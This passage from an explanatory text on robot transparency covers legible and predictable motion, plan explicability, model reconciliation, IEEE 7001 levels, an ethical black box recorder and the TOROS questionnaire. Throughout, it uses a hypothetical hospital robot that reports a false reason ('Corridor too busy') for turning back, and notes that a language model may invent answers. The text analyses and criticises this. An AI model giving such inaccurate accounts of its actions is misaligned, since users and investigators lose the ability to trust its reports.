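If we sample the movement only at these two moments, the weights T − t are 2 and 1. The straight reach scores (2 × 0.63 + 0.81) ÷ 3 = 0.69 for legibility, and the bent reach scores (2 × 0.73 + 0.86) ÷ 3 = 0.77. The straight reach is more predictable, scoring exp(−3.9), or about 0.020, compared with exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, for the bent reach. After one second the bent reach has made less progress towards the red cup, but it has also moved the hand further from the blue cup than it was at the start, which a robot reaching for the blue cup would have no reason to do.

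Bending the reach does not always make it more legible. If a third cup were added so that the target stood between two others, any detour would point towards a wrong cup, and the straight reach would be both the most legible and the most predictable.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the difference between legible and predictable movement on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. To measure legibility, they asked participants to stop the video as soon as they knew which of two objects the hand was reaching for. Early correct answers scored highest and wrong answers scored zero. The more legible movements averaged 6.75 and the more predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

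To measure predictability, the researchers asked other participants to draw the path they expected and then rate how well the video matched it. The straight path was rated the best match for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The cost function did not match what people expected of this robot. A robot that is predictable to its engineers may therefore surprise a nurse, even if both know its goal.

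The formula for legibility also fails when a robot exaggerates too much. Suppose the hand in the example swings a full metre to the right. It is now 92 cm from the red cup, more than twice as far as when it started, yet the formula still gives the red cup a probability of 94%. A person watching would probably conclude that something had gone wrong. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. Exaggeration within this limit made the movement more legible to the people who watched it, but beyond it they became less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

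### Explicability in planning

A delivery robot also chooses which tasks to do and in what order. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed that people understand such a plan by attaching a task label to each action, such as "collecting the medicine". The researchers trained a model on people's labels to estimate how explicable a new plan would be.

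Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, objected that an observer can label every action in a plan even if she would never have expected the plan. They define explicability as how close a plan is to the observer's expectations, given a known goal. This is nearly what Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa call predictability. Chakraborti and colleagues instead use "predictability" to mean how few ways of completing the plan the observer still considers possible.

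| Term | What the observer takes as known | When the robot does well |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | A set of possible goals | She identifies the actual goal early |
| Predictability, in work on movement | The goal | Its path matches her expectation |
| Explicability, in planning | The goal | Its plan is close to her expectation |
| Predictability, in planning | The goal | Few ways of finishing the plan remain |

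If two corridors of equal length lead to the ward, a nurse would find it reasonable for the robot to take either one, so both plans are explicable. Neither is predictable in the planning sense until the robot has chosen a corridor. If the robot enters a long service tunnel with only one exit, observers can predict the rest of its route, even if they did not expect it to use the tunnel.

The definitions also assume different things about the observer. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) points out that legibility assumes the observer is choosing among several hypotheses, one of which is true. Predictability assumes she has one true hypothesis, and explicability assumes she has one that may be false. In the paper's example, an office manager watches a robot that she thinks may be fetching either coffee or mail.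 The robot takes a route from which it can no longer reach the mail. By the standard definition the route is legible, because only coffee is left. But the robot might instead be going to empty a bin on the way, or to do something she has never thought of.

Sreedharan and colleagues add to the observer's list the hypothesis that she doesn't know how this robot works. Under this hypothesis, every behaviour is equally likely. A behaviour is then explicable to the extent that her other hypotheses account for it. This would also cover the robot hand that swung a metre away from both cups, since "it is broken" would become a better guess than "it is reaching for the red cup".

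The EU expert group's principle of explicability calls for openness about what a system can do and for explanations of its decisions. In planning, however, a robot can be explicable without disclosing anything, simply by doing what people expect, even if another plan would be faster. Suppose the nurses believe that the delivery robot avoids the east corridor so that patients can sleep, when in fact its wheels slip on the floor there. Its route is explicable in the planning sense because it matches their expectations, but the hospital would still fall short of the EU principle because the nurses don't know about the robot's limitation.

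### Explanation as model reconciliation

A robot can't always do what people expect. Its plan may look odd because it has to respect constraints that they don't know about. In that case it can keep the plan and correct their beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier planning software justified a plan in terms of its own model of the world, and the paper compares this kind of justification to a soliloquy. It may satisfy an engineer who knows that model, but it doesn't help somebody whose model is different.

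Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. The task is to carry a block to another place. Fetch's plan has four steps:

1. pick up the block;
2. tuck in the arm, which also lowers the torso;
3. drive;
4. put down the block.

An operator who thinks Fetch can drive in any posture would leave out the second step. If she overrides the robot and skips that step, it may topple over.

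Her model lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. The robot needs to tell her only the first. Once she knows it, she can't find a plan with fewer than four steps, and the robot's plan looks optimal to her.

Let π* be the robot's best plan and M̂ the person's model after the explanation. The explanation is complete if no plan is better than π* in M̂. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest complete explanation the minimally complete explanation. They also count a partial correction to the person's model as an explanation if it brings π* closer to optimal in that model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) later gives a stricter definition, which requires π* to be optimal in M̂.

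The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If the operator discovers that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouching step, because she doesn't know that tucking lowers it. A longer explanation avoids this by telling her both that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. The robot's plan then stays optimal in her model whichever remaining differences she discovers.

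Even with this explanation, the operator would understand why Fetch prepares before driving, but not why it tucks its arm instead of crouching. Knowing only those two facts, she would think that crouching works just as well, since either action lowers the torso in one step. The definition permits such ties.

Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving out true information by noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues. However, every correction must agree with the robot's own model. The message "Corridor too busy" from the hospital example would fail this requirement because the planning software never counted the people in the corridor.

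The researchers tested the method on standard planning problems, simulating people's mistaken beliefs by randomly deleting facts from the robot's model. In one set of problems, the two models differed in ten respects, but explanations of one or two facts were enough. In another set, with five differences, the exact method needed four or five facts, so its explanations were barely shorter, if at all, than a list of every difference. The search can also be slow, and on one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

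These tests did not involve people. The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's model, which in practice it would have to learn, and that the person can plan as well as the software. The shortest explanation may not be unique either. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some explanations more than others even when the theory treated them as equivalent.

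### Explainable agency

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous agent to explain its behaviour or plans when someone asks. Model reconciliation is one way to achieve it. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues write in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2019) that an explainable embodied agent, such as a robot, should be able to explain its reasoning, its view of its surroundings and its plans.

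The US defence research agency DARPA has listed questions that an explanation interface should answer. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) reproduces the list in a review of research on people and robots that share control of a task. A user should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Legible movement gives the user none of this information. If the delivery robot turned round clearly, the nurse would know at once that it was going back to the pharmacy, but not why it hadn't waited.

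Some of the questions are about a single event and others about the robot's general behaviour. One group in the review by Wallkötter and colleagues defines explainability as the ability to describe a policy (the robot's overall rule for choosing actions) and to respond to human collaborators. The delivery robot could describe its policy as "I go back whenever I can't see the floor". That would help a nurse plan the next delivery, but it wouldn't tell her whether the floor was the problem this time.

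### Transparent machines that nobody notices

In mechanical design, "transparent" has almost the opposite meaning. Alonso and de la Puente describe exoskeletons, robots that people wear, as transparent when they follow the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance. Similarly, a surgeon operating through a remote robot should feel as if she were touching the patient directly. Delays in the connection make the system less transparent because they make her notice the equipment.

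Users can also stop noticing a machine because it is easy to use. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) call this transparency-in-use, a term they take from Andrada and colleagues. The user's attention stays on the task, as a carpenter's stays on the nail rather than the hammer. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues contrast this with information transparency, the disclosure of how a system works, and argue that robots need both.

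Showing people how a robot works can conflict with letting them use it without noticing it. For example, a motorised trolley might help a hospital porter push a heavy load. When the motor responds smoothly, he forgets about it. If the trolley announced every adjustment, he would learn more about how it works, but he could no longer concentrate on the corridor. But a porter who has forgotten about the motor may be slow to realise that it is failing. A well-designed trolley would probably stay quiet in normal use and warn him when its assistance dropped.

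### A review of the field's terms

Wallkötter and colleagues examined how researchers use these words in work on robots and virtual characters. They searched a database of publications from 2009 to 2019, found 263 candidates and kept 32 papers. They sorted papers by the terms in their titles, listing twelve under transparency and nine under explainability, with two under both. Smaller groups of papers used expressivity, understandability, predictability or communicability, and five papers used none of the terms.

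Papers often used the same word for different things. Some defined transparency as a quality of an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intent, plans and reasoning, while others defined it as a robot's ability to show its human teacher what it had not yet learned. One group used explainability for model reconciliation, and another used it for warnings that reduce the chance of costly or dangerous failures in joint work. Conversely, papers on expressivity and communicability described much the same ability as papers on explainability.

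The reviewers found that a study's purpose strongly influenced how it defined an understandable robot. Researchers who wanted people to teach robots emphasised showing gaps in the robot's knowledge, while those interested in trust emphasised its uncertainty and inability. These different purposes seem to explain the variety of definitions better than carelessness does. A robot's teacher and its teammate need different information, and problems arise when someone applies a result about one to the other.

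Although the definitions differed, Wallkötter and colleagues found that every one described a capability of the agent or one of its modules, concerned the agent's internal workings, and had a human as the recipient. Their own definition covers agents that "provide information about their inner workings using social cues", such as gaze, gesture and speech, so that an observer can infer how or why the agents act as they do.

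The common ground may come partly from how the reviewers searched. They included only papers with some form of "transparent", "interpretable" or "explainable" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search would have missed a paper only about legibility, and legibility is not a category in the reviewers' table. Predictable movement, as Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa define it, also fits the reviewers' definition poorly, because a robot can move exactly as people expect without revealing anything about its inner workings.

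### The TOROS scale

Researchers who define transparency differently will also measure it differently. Some asked people only whether a robot was transparent or predictable. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire called the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS) to replace such single questions.

The questionnaire began with 64 statements, some taken from earlier studies, divided equally among four supposed dimensions: explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding" (a person's mental model of how the robot works). People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

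In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot heading for its charging station. The stories covered every combination of high and low explainability, legibility and predictability. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements to which people tend to give related answers. They removed statements that fitted no group well or belonged to several, and then those that nearly duplicated others. This left 26 statements in three groups, or factors. Meta-understanding did not form a separate group.

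| Factor | Statements | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | Whether the robot's functioning is a mystery, hard to make sense of or hard to picture; whether its objectives confuse them; whether they are unsure what it does or find that impossible to know; whether they can't comprehend its inner processes or explain its behaviour; and, scored in reverse, whether what it does and how it operates are clear |
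| Explainability | 7 | Whether its explanations are useful, detailed, clear and straightforward; whether it makes complex tasks easy to understand; whether they feel informed about its activities; whether it conveys its overall state |
| Predictability | 9 | Whether its behaviour is predictable and its actions obvious; whether its future actions are easy to foresee and its next steps clear; whether they feel confident predicting its moves and can anticipate what will follow; whether it gives helpful cues; and, scored in reverse, whether its next action is hard to tell and its behaviour unhelpful for predicting it |

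In the second experiment, the researchers translated the scale into German and Italian and showed 901 people a video of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving either transparently or not. People who saw the transparent version gave ratings about two points higher on the seven-point scale. The three-factor structure fitted the answers acceptably in English and Italian, but the German version missed several of the usual thresholds for fit.

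The scale also lacked scalar invariance, so an average of 5 in Germany and an average of 5 in Italy may reflect different perceptions, because people may answer some statements differently depending on the language. A company could use the scale to compare two robots among German users, but should be cautious about comparing German users with Italian ones.

### Perceived and actual transparency

Angelopoulos and colleagues say that TOROS measures perceived transparency, and their results show how far perception can differ from what a robot does. Changing the explanations in the picture stories affected ratings of Illegibility about four times as much as changing the robot's legibility did (effect sizes of 0.13 and 0.03). It also affected ratings of Predictability more than changing the robot's predictability did. A good explanation apparently makes everything about a robot seem clearer, so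 an engineer can't conclude from a low Predictability score that the robot's movements need work.

The Illegibility factor in TOROS measures whether people feel that they understand the robot, without checking whether they do. It also isn't the reverse of legibility as defined by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who asked people in their experiment to name the robot's goal and checked the answers.

A nurse who reads the hospital robot's message "Corridor too busy" may agree that the robot gives clear and useful explanations, even though the message has nothing to do with why it turned back. If the robot shows her the true cause in engineers' jargon, she will probably give it a low score. The scale would then rank a robot that gives misleading explanations above one that gives true ones. The low score would still be useful to the manufacturer as evidence that the nurse doesn't understand the true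 information. A high score is weaker evidence that she does understand, since she may only feel that she does.

Part of the case for the scale's validity has a similar weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite as evidence that people who perceived more transparency also reported more trust and acceptance. This is reasonable support for a measure of perceived transparency. But Jacovi and Miller argued that a good explanation should reduce trust in a system that doesn't deserve it, so a measure of actual transparency should sometimes rise as trust falls. The experiments didn't test this, because they didn't include a robot whose accurate explanations revealed that it was unreliable.

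Researchers could combine the ratings with a test of understanding. Nurses could fill in the questionnaire and then predict whether the robot will drive through once the corridor is empty. Nurses who read "Corridor too busy" might give the robot's explanations top marks but predict wrongly on a sunny afternoon.

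## What operators, bystanders, investigators and affected people need to know

When the hospital robot turns back before delivering the medicine, several people may want an explanation. The nurse wants to know how to get the delivery through. A visitor in the corridor wants to know whether the robot has seen her. If it hits her, an investigator will want to know what its sensors detected in the seconds before the collision. A patient whose insulin came late may want to know whether somebody made a mistake. No single message can serve all of them, so a claim that the robot is explainable is incomplete until its maker specifies to whom and for what purpose.

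Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that a machine's ethical behaviour should be transparent to the people who have a stake in it "to the extent and in a manner sufficient for their needs". They had in mind designers, users and regulators. Later lists of stakeholders are longer and differ in whom they include.

### The five groups in IEEE 7001

The transparency standard IEEE 7001 covers five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues explain what each group needs.

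Users need to predict what a robot will do. Someone who lives with a care robot might ask it, "What would you do if I fell down?" Bystanders need to recognise the robot as a machine, so it should identify itself at the start of an interaction. At higher levels of transparency, it should also give warnings and information about the data it collects, since it may record people who happen to be nearby.

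Certifiers need evidence that the robot meets its specification and suits its purpose, and may need source code and details of the training data. Investigators need a record of the events before an accident. Lawyers use the information the other groups receive, plus evidence about the manufacturer, such as whether it carried out an ethical risk assessment.

For each group, the standard has a scale from 0 to 5. An assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed robots already offered or could easily add, and made the higher levels more demanding than current practice. The 2021 draft had these levels for robots:

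| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
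| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's last action in displayed or spoken text | A log that also includes high-level decisions and follows an existing open or industry standard |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The level 4 log, with tools that help investigators visualise it |

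*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) quotes a definition of the missing user level as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's context and need for information.

The investigators' levels are cumulative. If the hospital robot's log contains only its sensor readings, the commands it received and its motor outputs, with dates and times, the robot reaches level 2. Adding the decision "return to pharmacy" would bring it to level 3, provided the log follows a recognised standard, and adding the reason, "floor detector below threshold", would bring it to level 4. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a robot could reach level 4 by answering hypothetical questions and still be unable to tell the nurse why it has just turned round.

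A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group.

### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate an assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that talks to children through an online chatbot. Its eyes are cameras that recognise faces, and its motorised limbs let it shuffle and crawl.

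An ethical risk assessment had already found that people could trip over the bear and that its batteries could overheat. The child might become addicted to it or believe that it cared for them, and both child and parents might trust it too much. Hackers might gain access to the bear, and images or voice clips might leak. The bear also had no data recorder, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added one.

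| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual tells parents about the risks, how to guard against hacking and how to check that personal data has been deleted; an online visual guide is for parents and children |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes from sleep mode |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The bear has a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can read how the manufacturer validated it |
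| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear logs sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can obtain the ethical risk assessment |

These scores leave gaps. If the bear tells a child something frightening, her parents can't ask it why, because that function belongs to level 3. An investigator may be able to recover what the child said, but a level 2 log need not contain the chatbot's decision or its reasons. A friend who comes to play when the bear is already awake won't hear the announcement. Nobody has to tell him that the bear's eyes are cameras either, because the requirement to inform bystanders about data collection starts at level 2.

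The "users" category also combines parents and children. Parents get the manual's warning about deception, although the child is the one who may be deceived. This is probably sensible, because a small child couldn't use the warning, but it means a good score for users doesn't show that the child understands anything.

An organisation can also use the levels to specify a robot before building it. Winfield and colleagues see value in asking why a robot doesn't need certain higher levels. In their example, an imaginary company called nextVac is designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. For similar reasons, the cleaner's log will record decisions without explanations. But the medicine robot also has few behaviours, and the nurse who could see that it had turned round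 still needed to know why.

### Who is on each list

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) start from "desiderata", the interests and demands that lead people to seek explanations. They reviewed more than 100 publications, listed 29 desiderata and matched them to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators.

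In their model, an explanation method provides information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding helps satisfy a desideratum. Context affects how well the last two steps work. The model helps locate failures. If the robot's screen shows engineers' jargon, the nurse receives information but doesn't understand it. If a patient learns that glare delayed her insulin but has no one to complain to, she understands what happened but still doesn't get what she wanted.

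The ISO/IEC specification on explainability has the longest list of stakeholders, which includes users, developers, product and service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, "AI subjects" (those a system affects) and authorities such as policy makers and regulators. According to the specification, these categories overlap and are not comprehensive.

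| Person or organisation | IEEE 7001 | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Applies the standard, but is not one of the five groups | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation that deploys the system | Applies the standard, but is not one of the five groups | As a user or service provider | Yes |
| Bystander | Yes | Possibly as an AI subject | Possibly as an affected party |
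| Person affected by a decision | Only as a member of the public | As an AI subject | Yes |
| Certifier or auditor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator | With certifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Accident investigator | Yes | No separate entry | No |
| Lawyer or expert witness | Yes | No separate entry | No |

The lists even classify the same person differently. ISO/IEC gives a loan applicant as an example of an end user. Langer and colleagues treat the loan officer as the user, which makes the applicant an affected party. The second classification is more helpful here because the officer can question and overrule the system, while the applicant may never see it.

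According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the needs of people affected by a system they don't use range from knowing that AI was involved to understanding a decision well enough to challenge it or the use of AI altogether. A patient waiting upstairs for insulin is one such person. Under IEEE 7001 she is at most a member of the wider public, and the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the public concern recognising a robot and knowing what data it collects. A robot could do well on these levels even if nobody told her why her medicine was late.

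Langer and colleagues assign 14 of their 29 desiderata to users but only four to affected parties: fairness, informed consent, morality and security, the last of which they assign to every class. They assign privacy only to users, and safety only to users and deployers. This makes little sense for a robot that shares a corridor with visitors, because it can film or run over people who aren't using it. The researchers warn that their classes come mainly from computer science and may leave people out, and that they often assigned desiderata by common sense. Nearly 80 of the publications they reviewed linked explanations to trust, while three linked them to informed consent.

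### A recorder for investigators

In 2021 there was no general standard for robot data recorders, so most robots could not have reached level 3 for investigators. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a first draft of such a standard for comment in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). They call the recorder, a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, an "ethical black box" because they think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one designed to interact with people) without it.

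One record in the box identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others contain operational data, which can include:

- the position the robot demanded from each motor and the position the motor reached
- the battery level, the wireless connection and readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors
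- sound clips and still images from the camera
- users' commands and the robot's replies
- a code for each decision, with a reason if there is one
- anything else the manufacturer chooses to define

The draft suggests default settings that log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The box logs commands when they occur. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so somebody has to secure the box soon after an accident.

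In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can compare that reason with the readings, but a nurse who sees only the message on a screen cannot.

A log still may not explain why a robot acted as it did. Suppose the medicine robot's box contains a washed-out image of the corridor, followed by the decision to return, with no reason given. Someone who knows the planning rules could work out that glare had blinded the floor detector, but someone else might notice six people in the image and blame the crowd. The detector's confidence would show which explanation was right, but the draft has no standard field for it, so it would be recorded only if the manufacturer had added one. The crucial image might also be missing, because a robot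 moving at one metre per second covers ten metres between images taken ten seconds apart.

Nearly all the operational fields are optional, including the decision and its reason. This is understandable, since robots have different sensors, but a box could conform to the draft and contain very little. The reason field also stores whatever text the robot's software sends. If the manufacturer connected it to the program that writes "Corridor too busy", the box would preserve that text with an exact time and a checksum. The checksum can reveal that a record has become corrupted, but a reason that was false from the start would still pass the check.

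The IEEE 7001 working group disagreed about whether a log was enough or had to come with some context. Context makes a log easier to understand, but a system that supplies it is also interpreting events, and its interpretation may contain errors or bias. An investigator therefore has good reason to want the raw data as well as any explanation.

Winfield and colleagues hope that the box will also help robots answer users who ask, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that a robot consulting its own box would break the rule that data should flow only from the robot to the box, which is meant to keep the recorder from affecting the robot's operation. A designer could perhaps keep a second copy of the log outside the box for answering questions.

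### What people ask household robots

IEEE 7001 has separate levels for "why" and "what if" questions, but people may want to ask a robot other things. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online. Participants saw a random selection from 15 short videos and 7 written reports of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes, cooking or feeding a cat. They wrote down what they would want to ask the robot and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer.

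The researchers collected 2,037 questions and kept 1,893. Most of those they discarded were commands, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" One researcher sorted the remaining questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
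| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of its own work | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
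| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Questions about potential problems were uncommon but received the highest importance rating, an estimated average of 4.01. "Why" questions, which receive most of the attention in research on explainable robots, averaged 3.58, higher only than questions about the robot's mental state, at 3.53.

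These results don't justify dropping "why" questions. The highest and lowest categories differed by less than half a point, and every category averaged above 3.5. The videos were clips from robot demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports described failures, such as a broken plate. People might value "why" questions more when a robot has just failed to deliver something they need.

The study suggests that a robot needs to answer many kinds of question besides "why" and hypothetical "what if" questions, which together made up only about one in seven. A good manual could answer many questions about abilities, but answering questions about the details of a task requires a record of what happened. The draft black box might not contain that record, because it has no standard field for which objects a robot handled or where it put them. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model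 without access to such records may make up an answer.

The questions also depended on who was asking and what they had seen. Task details were the subject of 36% of the questions about written reports but 16% of those about videos, which already showed many of the details. A nurse who finds the robot back at the pharmacy may therefore need a fuller account than one who watched it turn round. People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts, while more experienced people asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions.

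All the participants imagined a robot they could question at leisure. The study doesn't show what a visitor would ask when a robot came towards her, or what a patient would ask about a delivery she never saw.

### A scoresheet for explanations

Winikoff and colleagues argue that existing frameworks give too little guidance on what a good explanation requires. The self-assessment list that accompanies the EU guidelines has only two questions about explanation: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users about their understanding. IEEE 7001 is more specific, but they find it limited too. For a medical diagnosis system, one of the standard's examples, the assessment requires an interactive account of how the system works and answers to "why" and "what if" questions. It doesn't cover how anyone would know that an answer gives the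 system's actual reasons, how confident the system is, or whether a doctor can ask why it recommended one treatment rather than another.

The first criticism is partly unfair, because a made-up reason wouldn't meet the standard's definition of transparency. But the standard's levels for users only describe which functions a robot has, and don't include a way for an assessor to check that the robot's answers are true.

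The scoresheet that Winikoff and colleagues propose therefore has a section on veracity, which asks how reliable the explanations are and what makes them so. It also records:

- whether source code, training data, developers and trusted domain experts are available
- whether people can find out how the system works and how well it works, including its risks and limitations
- whether explanations adapt to the person, allow follow-up questions, and indicate the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalises
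- which types of question the system can answer, such as "why not?" or "what would have to change to get a different result?"
- whether the system generates explanations automatically or somebody has to put them together by hand

Explanations are most likely to be reliable if they come directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. Otherwise, an assessor can test them by looking for two situations where the stated reason applies equally but the system behaves differently. Suppose a robot meets four people in a hospital corridor on a sunny afternoon and turns back with the message "Corridor too busy". On a cloudy afternoon, it again meets four people but drives through. The number of people can't explain the difference, so the message fails the test.

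Winikoff and colleagues applied the scoresheet to six systems:

| System | What it can explain | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities in a city | Answers many types of question | Unknown, with no information on whether its answers match its actual reasons |
| Generator of medical scan images | How it works in general, with a confidence level for each image | No explanations of individual images to check |
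| Mobile robot that serves coffee | Many types of question, but developers have to extract the answers by hand | High, because the answers come from its planner |
| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Many types of question, automatically | High, because the answers come from logs |
| Groups of agents that learn by trial and error | A summary of their general behaviour and answers to three types of question | High, because the answers come from the module that produces the behaviour |
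| Taxi scheduler | Its planning, by hand, but not the actions it learned | High for the planning |

Whether ChatGPT or the coffee robot is more explainable depends on who needs the explanation. ChatGPT immediately answers almost anything an ordinary user asks, but she can't rely on its answers. With the coffee robot, she can't get an answer unless a developer is available. An investigator who has time and access to the developers would be much better off with the coffee robot.

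An explanation can be rated highly for reliability and still not suit every purpose. The learning agents' answers describe the paths they are likely to take, not one particular run. These answers could help an engineer decide whether to deploy the agents, but an investigator couldn't use them to establish what happened in an accident.

Unlike IEEE 7001, the scoresheet has no separate sections for different groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people moved between roles and took up other people's points of view. A nurse who writes an incident report about the robot, for example, is both a user and a kind of investigator. Anyone filling in the sheet still has to identify the stakeholders and their goals first, because an account adequate for an elderly person with a robot at home would not be adequate for the agency that certifies the robot. So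 far only its designers have used the scoresheet, and nobody has tested whether other assessors would rate the same systems the same way.

### When needs conflict

Investigators benefit from detailed records, but the records may contain information about other people. A camera image that proves there was glare in the corridor may also show a patient in a hospital gown. The specification for nextVac's cleaner rules out storing any personal data. The medicine robot could similarly log how much of each image was too bright and discard the image. This would be enough to explain the turn, but it would be less useful after a collision, when an investigator might need to see whether the robot had mistaken a crouching nurse for a box.

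Explanations can reveal private information. Winfield and colleagues note that RoboTED might disclose something personal about the child when it explains what it did. If the medicine robot told everyone in the corridor that it was hurrying because the patient in room 12 needed insulin, the explanation would be true and clear, but it would give the patient's medical information to people who shouldn't have it.

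Disclosure can also weaken security. A nurse can work better with the robot if she knows that bright light makes it turn back, but anyone else who knows this could stop a delivery with a strong torch. The hospital should probably tell her anyway, because the weakness is easy to discover and she needs to know about it on sunny afternoons. The argument for secrecy is stronger for details that visitors don't need, such as how to connect to the robot remotely, though a certifier may need them.

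How much information people can use depends on how much time they have. A visitor with a second to step aside can use a light or a clear change in the robot's direction. The nurse can read a sentence, and an investigator can spend weeks on a log. Adding more detail to the nurse's screen could make the robot harder for her to understand, even if the detail were all accurate. The pre-publication draft of the ISO/IEC (2025) explainability specification lists information overload and overly persuasive explanations among its concerns.

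Users and affected people may also want an explanation for opposite reasons. According to ISO/IEC, users who have followed an AI system's decision often want to be able to justify their actions to others. A nurse apologising for a late dose could do this with the explanation "Corridor too busy". The patient needs the actual cause, because nobody is to blame for a crowd, but the hospital may be at fault if it knew about the glare and could have fitted a blind.

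Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide how much transparency each group should get. They point to the British standard BS 8611, which *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The standard lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Such a list can help a hospital notice that a camera log threatens patients' privacy. The hospital still has to decide whether an investigator's need for the images outweighs their privacy, and patients and visitors will have a say only if somebody asks them.

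## Whether explanations help people control a robot

An explanation can tell a nurse why a hospital robot turned back without giving her any power over it. Explanations matter much more for some kinds of control than for others. The nurse may want to stop the robot, correct it while it is moving, or decide whether to send it out with the next dose of insulin. A fourth kind of control is holding someone accountable for what the robot did if a patient is harmed.

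### Stopping a robot

An emergency stop works without an explanation. Pressing the red button cuts power to the motors, whether the robot runs on a readable list of rules or an opaque network. Even a visitor who has never seen the robot can stop it as well as its designer can, provided they know what the button does and reach it in time.

In an emergency, there is usually no time for an explanation. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the collision avoidance systems that make aircraft swerve away from each other. Pilots normally defer to such a system in an emergency, but they can override it, for example when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden theirs. Pilots who judge correctly when to override the system have learned beforehand how it behaves.

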